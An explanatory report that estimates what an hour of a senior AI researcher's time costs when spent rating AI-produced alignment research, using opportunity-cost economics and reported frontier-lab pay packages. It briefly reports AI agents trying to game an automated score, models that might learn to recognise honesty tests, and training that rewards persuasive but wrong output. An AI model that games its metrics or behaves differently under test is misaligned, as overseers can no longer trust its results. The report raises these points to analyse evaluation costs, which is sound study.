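# What an hour of a senior AI researcher's time costs when it is spent rating AI-produced research

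## What it means to put a price on an hour of rating

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and to detect when they do not. AI systems now do a growing part of this work. They write research proposals, plan and run experiments, and draft papers. A computer can grade some of the results, but much of the rest needs a senior researcher, someone with enough experience to set research directions and whose judgement others rely on. Such people are scarce, and rating AI-produced research takes time away from their own research.

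A rating can be a score, a ranking or a written judgement. Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, can use ratings to decide which work to pursue, or to train later models to produce research that experts rate more highly. Training requires many ratings, so the cost of each hour then matters a good deal.

### Research without an answer key

Some alignment research can be scored automatically. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the AI company Anthropic gave nine copies of its model Claude a problem in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The score measures how much of the strong model's ability the teaching brings out, from 0 (no better than the teacher) to 1 (the best the strong model could do). Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days. The Claude agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and sent each idea to a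 server for a score. They reached 0.97 after five further days and 800 agent-hours, which cost about $22 each.

Anthropic picked the problem because it has a single objective measure of success, and warned that most alignment problems are less neat. Even so, some agents tried to game the score. The agents' best method produced no statistically significant improvement when the researchers tried it on a production-scale model.

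When results can be scored, models can also beat experts at choosing which experiments to run. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts a set of eight machine-learning problems, each with a numerical result. The strongest experts used 2.3 times as much compute (processing power) as the best model to reach the same results (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Because the results are numerical, nobody needs to pay a senior researcher to rate work like this.

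Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* why alignment research offers few such scores. They place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Experts can verify and agree on the result of a crisp task, such as a mathematical proof. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done them well. Capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able or cheaper to run, leans towards the crisp end because researchers can train a model, test it on a benchmark, adjust it and repeat.

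The result that matters in alignment research is whether a model will misbehave once people use it for serious work, but nobody can safely release a dangerous model to find out. Researchers therefore use stand-ins, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and measurements of a model's internal activity. Somebody then has to judge how far a good result on a stand-in predicts how the model will behave in serious use, because a model that passes every honesty test might be honest or might have learned to recognise the tests.

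Proposals are even harder to check, because the experiments haven't been run yet. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), researchers scored AI-written safety proposals from 1 to 5. Polish is a poor guide to the quality of such proposals. *IdeaTaste* (2026) reports a blinded expert review in which AI-written proposals from several research areas trailed human papers least in presentation and most in expected success, so a rater who skims will mostly see the presentation, which AI does well.

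Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), thinks the checking problem is less severe than this, because a lot of alignment work is ordinary empirical science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. He expects more trouble with conceptual research, which people can test only by thinking about it. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that scientists correct their errors by trying again, and that a wrong verdict on a dangerous model may not leave them that chance. They disagree about how far to trust expert judgement, but both views leave experts with a lot of judging to do. Bowkis and colleagues compare the experts' eventual role to that of a funding body evaluating the results of a grant.

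### From a rating to a reward signal

A reward signal is the number that training pushes a model to increase. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same request and a grader scores each one. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a model drafts four experiment plans, and an expert scores them 40, 45, 55 and 60. The average is 50, so training makes plans like the ones that scored 55 and 60 more likely, and plans like the other two less likely. The process then repeats with new plans.

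Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how many expert judgements it takes to train a model to write research plans. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote 1,000-word plans for the best first experiment on a given alignment proposal. The proposals, about 360 in total, came from two programmes for new researchers. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, graded the plans in place of a human expert. When it graded every plan, training used up to roughly 100,000 graded plans, which Ye and Benton call impractical for real training.

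The usual way to economise on expert time is to train a proxy reward model to imitate the expert's ratings and grade in the expert's place. But training on the proxy's scores also rewards work that the proxy overrates. After a while, the proxy's scores keep rising while the expert's scores fall, which researchers call over-optimisation. To counter this, Ye and Benton periodically collect new expert judgements on the latest plans, retrain the proxy and continue training. This matched the results of full expert grading with a tenth of the expert's judgements. Their lightest version for experiment plans still used 3,000 judgements at the start and 1,500 more in each later round.

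The expert's written comments mattered more than the scores. In a parallel experiment on short stories, a proxy that learned from scores alone went wrong within 200 training steps each time, while one that learned from comments alone did as well as one that had both. Useful ratings therefore include reasons, which take longer to write than a number. Human experts also disagree with one another in ways that a single AI grader does not, so a real programme may need more judgements than these.

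Some developers try to do almost entirely without experts. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) cites the high cost of expert curation and instead uses models to extract both research goals and marking schemes from documents that experts had already written. Human graders validated the result at the end.

Mistakes in the ratings carry over to the model however it is trained on them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval leaves errors concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, and that the volume of AI output may push reviewers to hurry. The value of an hour of rating therefore depends on how carefully it is done. A careful hour can improve every later plan the model writes, while a careless one could have negative value because it can teach the model to be persuasive and wrong.

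### The hour that goes missing

The opportunity cost of an hour is the value of the best other use of it. For a senior researcher who rates, that is usually research, and the research to count is whatever they would drop to make time for rating. People tend to do their most valuable work first, so a researcher who loses one hour a week will skip a third pass over a draft rather than the meeting that settles the direction of a project.

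Suppose, for example, that a researcher's h-th hour of research in a week is worth 1,000 − 20h dollars to her laboratory. The first hour is worth $980 and the fortieth $200, and the average over a 40-hour week is $590. The first hour of rating displaces only the marginal hour of research, which is the fortieth and least valuable, so it costs the laboratory $200. Pricing it at the average would overstate the cost almost threefold.

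The cost climbs as rating takes up more of the week:

| Hour of rating | Hour of research it displaces | Opportunity cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 40th | $200 |
| 3rd | 38th | $240 |
| 5th | 36th | $280 |
| 6th | 35th | $300 |
| 10th | 31st | $380 |
| 20th | 21st | $580 |
| 40th | 1st | $980 |

Now suppose each hour of rating is worth $300. Five hours are worth $1,500 and displace research worth $1,200, a gain of $300 a week. A sixth hour would add nothing, because it would displace $300 of research for $300 of rating. The best split is therefore 35 hours of research and 5 of rating. A manager who compared $300 with the $590 average would rule out rating altogether and miss that gain. The average is the right figure for deciding whether to move this researcher to rating full time, because that would displace all 40 hours of research.

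The same reasoning works for any two uses of time. If the last hour of rating is worth more than the last hour of research, moving an hour from research to rating gains the difference, and if it is worth less, moving an hour the other way does. Time is well divided when the two are worth the same, because then no move helps. Marshall illustrated this rule in *Principles of Economics* (1890) with a housewife dividing yarn between socks and vests, who has judged correctly if the last bundle of yarn used for each does equal good.

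In symbols, let R(r) be the total value of r hours of research, Q(q) the total value of q hours of rating, and H the hours in the week. The problem is to make R(r) + Q(q) as large as possible while r + q = H. The standard method attaches a multiplier, λ, to the limit on hours and maximises

R(r) + Q(q) + λ(H − r − q).

Setting the derivatives with respect to r and q to zero gives R′(r) = Q′(q) = λ, where R′ and Q′ are the values of one more hour of each activity. In the example, 1,000 − 20r = 300, so r = 35, q = 5 and λ = 300.

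Economists call λ the shadow price of the hour, which is how much the total would rise if the researcher had one more hour. Scott Atkinson's encyclopedia entry *Shadow Prices* defines the term as a resource's value to the decision maker, and a resource can have such a value even if it isn't sold in any market. In the example, a 41st hour would go to rating and bring in $300. Before anyone wanted ratings, it would have gone to research and brought in $180. The new use has made her time more valuable, though her pay has not changed.

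The example assumes that an hour of rating takes away only an hour of research. If the research needs a long unbroken stretch, an hour of rating in the middle of an afternoon can spoil more than an hour of it.

### Four prices for the same hour

When people ask what an expert's hour costs, they may have any of four sums in mind.

The cash rate is what the rater receives for rating. An outside expert may charge by the hour. A salaried researcher who rates at a manager's request usually gets no extra pay, so the cash rate is zero and the rating looks free by that measure.

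Compensation cost is what the employer spends on the researcher's salary, bonus, stock and benefits. This report converts it to an hourly rate by dividing the annual total by 2,000 working hours, so each $100,000 a year comes to $50 an hour. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the same figure for injury rates in *How To Compute Your Firm's Incidence Rate for Safety Management*, counting 100 employees as 200,000 hours at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. AI researchers often work longer weeks, so as a check, a year of 3,000 hours (60 a week) lowers the $50 to about $33. Both rates are averages over the year and don't reflect that some hours are more productive than others.

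In the example, the shadow price of an hour is $300, which is what a marginal hour is worth to the employer. A laboratory deciding whether to ask for one more hour of rating should compare the benefit with this sum, because it pays the salary however the researcher spends the hour. The shadow price can differ from the compensation cost. If the laboratory spends $500,000 a year on the researcher, an hour costs it $250 in compensation but is worth $300 at the margin. Atkinson lists several reasons a market price and a shadow price can differ, including monopsony power, the leverage of a buyer who faces few competitors.

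The value of the hour to society also includes gains and losses to people outside the company. If a company publishes a method for catching deceptive models, its rivals' customers benefit too, but their benefit doesn't add to the company's revenue. Research can also do harm that costs the company nothing.

Counting these effects can change the best use of the hour as well as its price. Suppose society values this person's research at twice what the laboratory does, and her rating at three times, or $900 an hour. The 27th hour of research is then worth $920 to society and the 28th $880, so the best week for society has 27 hours of research and 13 of rating, compared with 35 and 5 for the laboratory.

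## What frontier laboratories pay, converted to an hourly rate

Compensation is the easiest of the four prices to find. Journalists report the larger offers, recruiters discuss going rates, and companies must publish their staff costs before selling shares to the public. Many packages cover several years, so the first step is to divide by the number of years. A package of $4 million over four years comes to $1 million a year, or $500 an hour over a 2,000-hour working year.

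The pay figures behind these hourly rates are often unreliable. Much of a large package is usually stock that vests over time, so an employee who leaves early forfeits the unvested part. The largest totals tend to be maximums that assume every bonus and a strong share price. Few of the figures come from the employer. Some are journalists' reports from unnamed sources, some are offers that the researcher turned down, and the company or the researcher has flatly denied a few.

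### Pay before the bidding war

AI researchers were expensive long before 2025. When Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's staff cost about $345,000 each a year ($172.50 an hour), by the New York Times's estimate. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that top pay had reached $500,000 by 2017 ($250 an hour) and that packages for the most senior software engineers passed $700,000 around 2023 ($350 an hour).

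For ordinary research jobs at Meta in 2025, Lutz (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam*, gives a range from $305,000 a year at mid-level to $581,000 for senior scientists, with a median of about $400,000. The divisions are:

- $305,000 ÷ 2,000 = $152.50 an hour
- $400,000 ÷ 2,000 = $200 an hour
- $581,000 ÷ 2,000 = $290.50 an hour

The same article reports that Meta's best-paid research engineers earn a base salary of up to $440,000, and that stock and bonuses can double or triple the total. That would be $880,000 to $1.32 million a year, or $440 to $660 an hour. It would be odd for a top engineer to earn so much more than a senior scientist, so the scientists' figures may leave out part of their stock. If they do, $291 an hour is too low for a senior researcher at Meta even before the bidding began.

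### The bidding of 2025

Meta had fallen behind its rivals, and its Llama 4 model had received a lukewarm response. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, made a list of researchers to recruit for a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and visited some of them at home.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of Meta's competitor OpenAI, gave the first very large figure. In June 2025 he said on his brother's podcast that Meta was offering many OpenAI staff signing bonuses of around $100 million, and more than that in yearly pay, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. At face value, $100 million a year is $50,000 an hour, assuming 2,000 working hours a year. A $100 million signing bonus spread over four years would add $12,500 an hour.

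Meta and one of the supposed recipients pushed back against the talk of huge signing bonuses. Several outlets had suggested that Lucas Beyer and two colleagues, who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta, got $100 million for signing. Beyer called this "fake news", according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg*. Altman was not the one paying, and soon afterwards he told OpenAI's researchers that Meta had missed its first choices and gone far down its list. Altman's $100 million figure is best treated as disputed.

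The dispute may be more about the form of the money than the amount. In July, WIRED reported packages of up to $300 million over four years, and Axios reported offers that could exceed $100 million in total compensation in the first year. A first-year total of that size, made up of salary, bonus and stock, could easily turn into a "signing bonus" in the retelling. The WIRED figure converts as follows:

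- $300 million ÷ 4 years = $75 million a year
- $75 million ÷ 2,000 hours = $37,500 an hour

These were reported offers, and the $300 million was the top of the range.

Accounts differ on how much of the money was safe. Axios says the packages were often weighted heavily towards stock options, which could lose most of their value if Meta's share price fell. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* emphasises large sums that recruits could use at once, along with compensation for the stock they gave up by leaving their old employers. Lutz mentions stock that often vests immediately. The mix probably varied between recruits, and it affects the hourly rate considerably. If stock made up 80% of a $300 million package and the share price halved, the package would lose 40% of its value and the hourly rate would drop from $37,500 to $22,500.

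Ruoming Pang, who had run the team behind Apple's AI models, was one of the first recruits whose pay was reported. Bloomberg put his package at more than $200 million over several years, which Apple declined to match. At 2,000 hours a year, $200 million works out to $50 million a year and $25,000 an hour over four years, or $40 million a year and $20,000 an hour over five. Both annual figures are consistent with Bloomberg's other description of the offer as tens of millions of dollars a year.

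Matt Deitke was 24 and had left the University of Washington without finishing. At the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle he had started Molmo, an AI system that works with images and text. The New York Times reported that he joined Meta for $250 million over four years, of which up to $100 million could come in the first:

- $250 million ÷ 4 years = $62.5 million a year
- $62.5 million ÷ 2,000 hours = $31,250 an hour

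If he received $100 million in the first year, that year's rate was $50,000 an hour and the other three years averaged $25,000. Meta declined to comment on what it pays its AI recruits, so the reported figure is unconfirmed.

The largest offer of all went to Andrew Tulloch. He had spent 11 years at Meta, left for OpenAI in 2023, and then co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered him a billion-dollar package that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years:

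- $1.5 billion ÷ 6 years = $250 million a year
- $250 million ÷ 2,000 hours = $125,000 an hour

The $125,000 hourly rate is a ceiling, because the $1.5 billion total assumed top bonuses and an excellent run for Meta's shares, and any term longer than six years would lower the rate. A flat $1 billion over six years comes to about $83,000 an hour. Tulloch turned the offer down. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the account of the offer "inaccurate and ridiculous", though the statement Axios quoted contained no alternative figure.

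What Meta paid for Alexandr Wang, one of its most expensive hires, can't be converted to an hourly rate. He joined when Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, the company he ran, for a 49% stake, and the price doesn't separate the stake from the hire.

OpenAI responded with retention bonuses of as much as $1.5 million each. A bonus of that size adds $750 an hour to a person's ordinary pay if spread over one year, or $375 if spread over two. OpenAI also sped up the vesting of new employees' stock and, Quartz reported, dropped the six-month wait before any of it vested. Elon Musk's xAI hired more than a dozen researchers and engineers from Meta, and Musk told people that xAI's stock had more room to grow.

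Even the largest of these retention bonuses is less than 2% of $100 million. Most researchers at frontier laboratories never had an offer from Zuckerberg, so the company averages are a better guide to their pay.

### What an average employee costs

OpenAI's stock compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to investor projections obtained by the Wall Street Journal. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is $750 an hour. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) puts the workforce at about 4,000, which makes the total roughly $6 billion. Google's stock compensation before it went public in 2004 averaged about $250,000 per employee in inflation-adjusted dollars, or about $125 an hour.

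The $750 leaves out salaries. Many OpenAI jobs start at just over $200,000, which adds at least $100 an hour and brings the average to around $850, before benefits and payroll taxes.

A few very large grants can also pull an average well above what most people get. The real distribution isn't public, but suppose 40 of OpenAI's 4,000 employees, or 1%, each received $50 million in stock. They would receive $2 billion, a third of the $6 billion total, and the other 3,960 would average about $1.01 million, or $505 an hour.

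The best figures come from Anthropic, which had to publish its costs in order to sell shares. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, works out a cost of $106,920 per person per month for the third quarter of 2026. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*, relays Business Insider's account of the same prospectus, which gives 5,300 employees and a total of slightly over $1.7 billion. The steps are:

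- $1.7 billion ÷ 5,300 employees = about $320,750 per person for the quarter
- $320,750 ÷ 3 months = about $106,920 a month
- $106,920 × 12 months = about $1.28 million a year
- $1.28 million ÷ 2,000 hours = about $642 an hour

This total covers salaries, bonuses, benefits, the company's payroll taxes and stock, so it is much closer to the full cost of compensation than OpenAI's figure is. Stock accounts for $1.1 billion of it, or about $415 of the $642 hourly rate, and the remaining $227 or so is cash, benefits and tax. The stock figure is an accounting expense, and employees may receive far more or far less when they sell their shares.

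Other published figures roughly agree. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives personnel expenses of $3.152 billion for the first half of the year, and 杨 gives $4.8 billion for the first nine months. The difference implies about $1.65 billion for the third quarter, which is within about 3% of the reported figure, and rounding could account for most of the gap.

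However, $642 may be too low, because Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on the last day of the quarter but fewer before that. Its workforce grew from roughly 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 at the end of September 2026. At a steady growth rate of about 8.6% a month, it would have averaged about 4,700 people during the third quarter. Dividing the same $1.7 billion among 4,700 people gives about $724 an hour.

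Under the same assumption, the average workforce in the first half of 2026 was about 3,270, and the cost was about $965 an hour. These figures are rough because hiring was probably not that even. Even if Anthropic had already employed all 5,300 people in January, the cost for the first half would still have been $595 an hour. A fair estimate for an average Anthropic employee over the year is $600 to $950 an hour.

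Both companies' averages cover everyone on the payroll, including salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. Researchers probably cost more than the average, but the average also limits how much more. Suppose a third of Anthropic's employees are researchers who cost twice as much as everyone else. If A is the company average and x is what a non-researcher costs, then

A = ⅓ × 2x + ⅔ × x = 4x/3,

so x is three quarters of A and a researcher costs 1.5 times A. With A at $642, that is $963 an hour. If researchers cost three times as much as everyone else, the answer is about $1,160. Even if the other two thirds worked for nothing, researchers could not average more than three times A, or about $1,900. A smaller research staff would raise that limit (a fifth of the workforce gives about $3,200), but no plausible share brings the average researcher anywhere near Deitke's $31,250. His reported package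 would pay for nearly 49 average Anthropic employees.

Outside estimates of researchers' pay are similar. Tim Tully, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, told Fortune in 2025 that research scientists at a late-stage start-up can receive stock grants of $2 million to $4 million. A grant of that size adds $250 to $500 an hour to salary if it vests over four years, as is common, or $1,000 to $2,000 an hour if the employee gets that much every year.

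### Pay in late 2026

Chinese laboratories now pay some researchers as much as American laboratories pay on average. Specialists in training models or in the computing systems behind them, with three to five years' experience at ByteDance, DeepSeek or Moonshot, which makes Kimi, routinely get 10 million yuan a year or more in cash and stock. That is about $1.39 million, or $695 an hour. Recruiters think an employer now needs to offer at least 20 million yuan a year to attract a senior DeepSeek researcher, which is about $2.78 million, or $1,390 an hour. The pay figures come from ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), which draws on recruiters and the Chinese outlet Tech Planet.

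The rise began in late 2025, when a large technology company offered engineers at the leading model start-ups triple their salaries, and the start-ups raised pay to keep them. Recruiters are well placed to know how much pay it takes to get someone to change jobs, but they also gain when employers believe the figure is high. The 20 million yuan is the pay needed to hire a senior researcher away from DeepSeek, where departures have been rare, so DeepSeek may pay the researchers who stay less than that.

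Andrew Tulloch left Meta in September 2026. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, described him as famous for being among the best-paid employees in the technology industry, and wrote that he had delayed leaving until Meta launched its new Muse models and assistant. Some coverage of his departure implies that Meta hired him for more than $1 billion. Kabir, for example, mentions an unnamed researcher who left Meta after a year and whose recruitment package was reportedly worth that much.

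Tulloch refused the billion-dollar package and joined Meta some months later on terms that neither side has disclosed, according to 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. His second spell at the company lasted about 11 months (Oral, 2026, *Zuckerberg’in peşinden koştuğu yapay zekâ yıldızı Meta’dan ayrılıyor*). Because the terms are unknown, we cannot reliably say how much of his stock had vested or what his hours cost Meta.

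Vesting could have greatly changed what Tulloch earned per hour under the original offer. If he had accepted $1.5 billion over six years and it had vested evenly each month, 11 months would have earned him 11/72 of the total, or about $229 million, which is $125,000 for each hour he worked. If none of it had vested until he had worked a full year, a common condition for stock, he would have left with nothing from that package.

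Laboratories were still hiring researchers from each other at the time. In August 2026 Barret Zoph left OpenAI for Google and Luke Metz left it for Meta. Both had co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Tulloch. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three senior researchers to start a company. The coverage gave no pay figures for these moves.

### From ordinary to extreme packages

A senior researcher at a frontier laboratory probably costs between $600 and $2,000 an hour, assuming a 2,000-hour working year. The lower figure is close to Anthropic's average for all staff. The upper figure is a little above the highest average possible for Anthropic's researchers if they made up a third of its workforce. A senior DeepSeek researcher's hourly cost falls within this range. For late 2026, $1,000 is a reasonable single figure, though some senior people certainly cost more. Non-profit safety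 organisations pay much less.

Ruoming Pang's $25,000 an hour is almost 18 times the $1,390 of a senior DeepSeek researcher. Packages as large as Pang's or larger went to a handful of people whom Meta wanted for building more capable models, and they are a poor guide to what most raters of alignment research would cost.

The hourly rate depends more on which researcher is chosen than on how many hours they work. A 3,000-hour year, instead of 2,000 hours, lowers the hourly rate from $1,000 to $667. The table gives both rates for each package. Either rate may not equal the value to the laboratory of one more hour of the researcher's time.

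| Package | Status | Dollars a year | Per hour at 2,000 hours | Per hour at 3,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta research scientist, mid-level, 2025 | Reported | $305,000 | $153 | $102 |
| Meta research scientist, median, 2025 | Reported | $400,000 | $200 | $133 |
| Meta research scientist, senior, 2025 | Reported | $581,000 | $291 | $194 |
| Average Anthropic employee, third quarter of 2026 | Calculated from the company's published costs | $1.28 million | $642 | $428 |
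| Core model specialist in China, late 2026 | Reported, partly from recruiters | $1.39 million | $695 | $463 |
| Average OpenAI employee, 2025, stock only | Reported from projections for investors | $1.5 million | $750 | $500 |
| Senior DeepSeek researcher, price to hire away, late 2026 | Recruiters' estimate | $2.78 million | $1,390 | $927 |
| Ruoming Pang, $200 million, assuming four years | Reported | $50 million | $25,000 | $16,667 |
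| Matt Deitke, $250 million over four years | Reported | $62.5 million | $31,250 | $20,833 |
| Meta's top offers, $300 million over four years | Reported | $75 million | $37,500 | $25,000 |
| Altman's account of Meta's offers, $100 million a year | Disputed | $100 million | $50,000 | $33,333 |
| Andrew Tulloch, up to $1.5 billion over six years | Reported offer, disputed by Meta and refused | $250 million | $125,000 | $83,333 |

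## Why pay differs from the value of one more hour

Matt Deitke's reported package of $250 million over four years works out at $31,250 an hour, and Meta presumably expected at least that much in return. But some of the return may come from things other than his hours, such as what he already knows or the fact that no rival employs him. Some of his hours are also worth more than others, and rating takes the place of the less valuable ones. Both points would make $31,250 too high an estimate of what one more hour is worth. It could instead be too low if the employer faces little competition, because it can then pay people less than their work is worth.

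### What a package finally pays

Researchers often receive less than the headline total. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Meta typically ties stock grants to performance and may release them over more than the usual four years. Some large signing bonuses in the industry also have a clawback, which requires employees who leave early to repay part of the money, as 宁 (2026) explains in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*.

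Performance conditions can greatly reduce the expected value of a pay package. Meta has given senior executives awards worth nearly $1 billion that pay out only if the company's market value grows enough, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Meta’s New Executive Pay Plan Ties Nearly $1 Billion to Stock Performance*. The terms for Meta's researchers aren't public, but if half of a $250 million package had an even chance of paying nothing, the expected total would be $187.5 million, or about $23,400 an hour.

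Leaving early reduces both total pay and hours worked, so its effect on the hourly rate depends on when the stock vests. If $250 million vests in four equal yearly instalments and the researcher leaves after 18 months, Meta has paid $62.5 million for 3,000 hours, or about $20,800 an hour. If $100 million vests in the first year and the researcher leaves at the end of it, the rate is $50,000 an hour. According to OODA Loop's *Here’s What Mark Zuckerberg Is Offering Top AI Talent*, which relays WIRED's reporting, the first year's stock vests immediately, so an early exit could raise the hourly rate for Meta's largest offers.

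Early exits are common. 宁 cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that Meta hired 778 research scientists in the year to August 2026 and lost 785. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that Meta hired three people for each one who left in 2025, but that count includes engineers.

Part of a pay package may also replace stock that the researcher gave up at the old employer. If $80 million of the $250 million replaced such stock, the researcher would gain only $170 million by moving, or $21,250 per hour of the new job. Meta would still pay the full $31,250 per hour. That amount would depend partly on how well the old employer's shares had done, which has little to do with the researcher's next hour of work.

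When stock rises after it is granted, employees earn more than their employer agreed to pay. In October 2025, more than 600 OpenAI employees reportedly sold about $6.6 billion of their shares, and 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million each. If one of them had received $500 of stock for each hour worked and the shares had then risen tenfold, the employee would have made $5,000 an hour, although OpenAI had agreed to pay $500. The other $4,500 would have come from investors raising their estimate of the whole company's worth.

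### Know-how that arrives once

A researcher who has trained a frontier model knows which methods worked and which wasted months. Ng (2025), in *Why Meta Is Paying AI Engineers $100M*, writes that one reason for Meta's offers is that a hire may bring insight into a competitor's technology as well as future work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of $100 million secrets that are "a few lines of code" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He was asking for government help against industrial espionage, so he had a reason to put the figure high.

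Chinese researchers use the word "recipe" for this kind of knowledge, which includes the model's size, the mix of training data, the training method and many small tricks. One full experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan in compute, and sometimes more than 100 million, according to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. A hire who already knows the result can therefore save a company more than a year of their pay. Some candidates reveal details in job interviews, so the rival company learns them without paying for any of the candidate's time.

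Suppose $50 million of a researcher's pay package is for knowledge of a recipe. At 2,000 working hours a year, that adds $6,250 to each hour if the researcher stays four years and $25,000 if they leave after one, though the company learns the same thing either way. An hour spent rating in the third year takes none of that knowledge away, so the $50 million should be subtracted from the package before calculating what the hour costs.

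Some of an experienced hire's value does depend on the hours they work. Someone who has watched many training runs fail can spot the next failure early, and the company loses the use of that skill while they are rating. Only the pay that went toward specific facts the hire brought should be deducted when estimating the value of an hour, and outsiders can't tell how much of any package that was.

### Keeping a person from a rival

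A laboratory may also pay for a researcher to keep them from a competitor. Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023), in *Startup Acquisitions*, model this for two competing firms that can each buy a start-up for its staff. As an illustration, suppose a firm earns $100 million, and hiring a team for $20 million would raise its earnings to $110 million. The firm would lose $10 million by hiring the team. But if it expects its rival to hire the team otherwise, and its own earnings to fall to $70 million as a result, it does better to hire the team and have $90 million left after paying for it.

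The team adds $10 million, and losing it to the rival would cost the firm $30 million, so the firm would pay up to $40 million. More generally, if V is what a laboratory gains from a person's work and L is what it would lose if a rival employed them, the most it should bid is V + L. Only V depends on how the person spends their hours, because a researcher who spends an afternoon rating is still not working for a rival.

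Companies sometimes pay for L alone. Google DeepMind has put some senior researchers who quit on a year of paid leave, during which they may not take another job, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. An insider at a large Chinese company said in 华尔街见闻's article that the company had identified a competitor's ten most important people. If they refused to join, the company encouraged them to found start-ups and offered to help find investors. The competitor would then lose them even though the company got none of their hours.

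Broader data suggest that pay can rise while output falls. Akcigit and Goldschlag, in *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?*, followed more than 760,000 American inventors and found that those hired by established firms earned 12.6% more than those hired by young firms, while their innovative output fell by 6% to 11%. This fits their model, in which an established firm hires an inventor and then shelves an idea that would have threatened its business. Established firms may also put inventors on useful work that the output measure misses.

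Hiring researchers to keep them from competitors raises pay most when researchers are hard to replace. *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025) uses US patents from 1970 to 2019 to estimate that a 1% rise in the payoff to inventing in a field attracts only 0.14% more inventors. At that rate, doubling the payoff would attract about 10% more inventors. An established firm that hires aggressively can therefore make researchers too expensive for new competitors.

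None of this settles how much of an AI researcher's pay is for denial, meaning keeping that person away from rivals. If a senior DeepMind researcher costs $1,000 an hour, a year of paid leave costs about $2 million, so denial must be worth at least that much to Google. That is far less than the $31 million a year that half of Deitke's package would represent. Denial also ends when the person leaves. Google paid more than $2 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer and part of his team from the start-up Character.AI, and he left for OpenAI in June 2026, as Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports.

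### Small differences in skill at a large scale

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen asked why the best performers in many professions earn so much more than the next best. The Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars* notes that audiences often struggle to notice more than a minor difference between them. Rosen argued that people prefer the best even at a higher price because several mediocre performances don't add up to one excellent one. He also argued that when one performer can reach a huge audience at little extra cost, the size of the audience multiplies a slight advantage.

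A larger compute budget makes an AI researcher's skill more valuable, as a larger audience does for a performer's. Suppose two researchers compete to direct $10 billion of compute a year. One would make it 5% more productive and the other 4.9%. The difference of 0.1 percentage points is worth $10 million a year, or $5,000 an hour. If the second researcher would take the job for $1 million, the company could pay the first up to $11 million, which is 11 times as much for a 2% advantage in skill.

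This pay can match the value of the work, so it isn't a reason to discount a star's time while the star is directing that compute. But it is a limited guide to the value of anyone else's time. The same person might add much less in a job with a smaller budget, and a colleague who is almost as good may cost a tenth as much. A laboratory that needs a rater should ask whether the colleague's judgement would be good enough.

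Reputation can widen the difference further. Autor (2026) points out in the lecture slides *Superstars & Mediocrities* that people whose talent is known can earn large premiums even when that talent is mediocre, because it is hard to find out who is talented. An employer may pay extra for someone who has already led a successful training run even if an untested researcher would do as well. A recruiter quoted in 华尔街见闻's article says about 200 people in China can lead large-scale training of a new model. The recruiter may be counting only people who have had the chance to do it, since few companies own enough chips to offer that chance.

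### When the employer has the upper hand

Monopsony power pushes pay below the value of an hour. An employer with few competitors for researchers may have to raise everyone's pay to attract one more, so it hires fewer people and pays each of them less than the value they add.

The size of the shortfall depends on how readily people join or leave when pay changes. Let n be the number of researchers a laboratory employs, V(n) the total value of their work and w(n) the pay needed to attract that many. The laboratory chooses n to maximise V(n) − w(n)n, which gives

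V′(n) = w(n) + n·w′(n) = w(1 + 1/ε),

where V′ is the value of one more researcher and ε is the percentage by which the supply of researchers to this laboratory grows when it raises pay by 1%. If ε is 4, pay is 80% of the value of the last researcher hired. If ε is 1, it is half.

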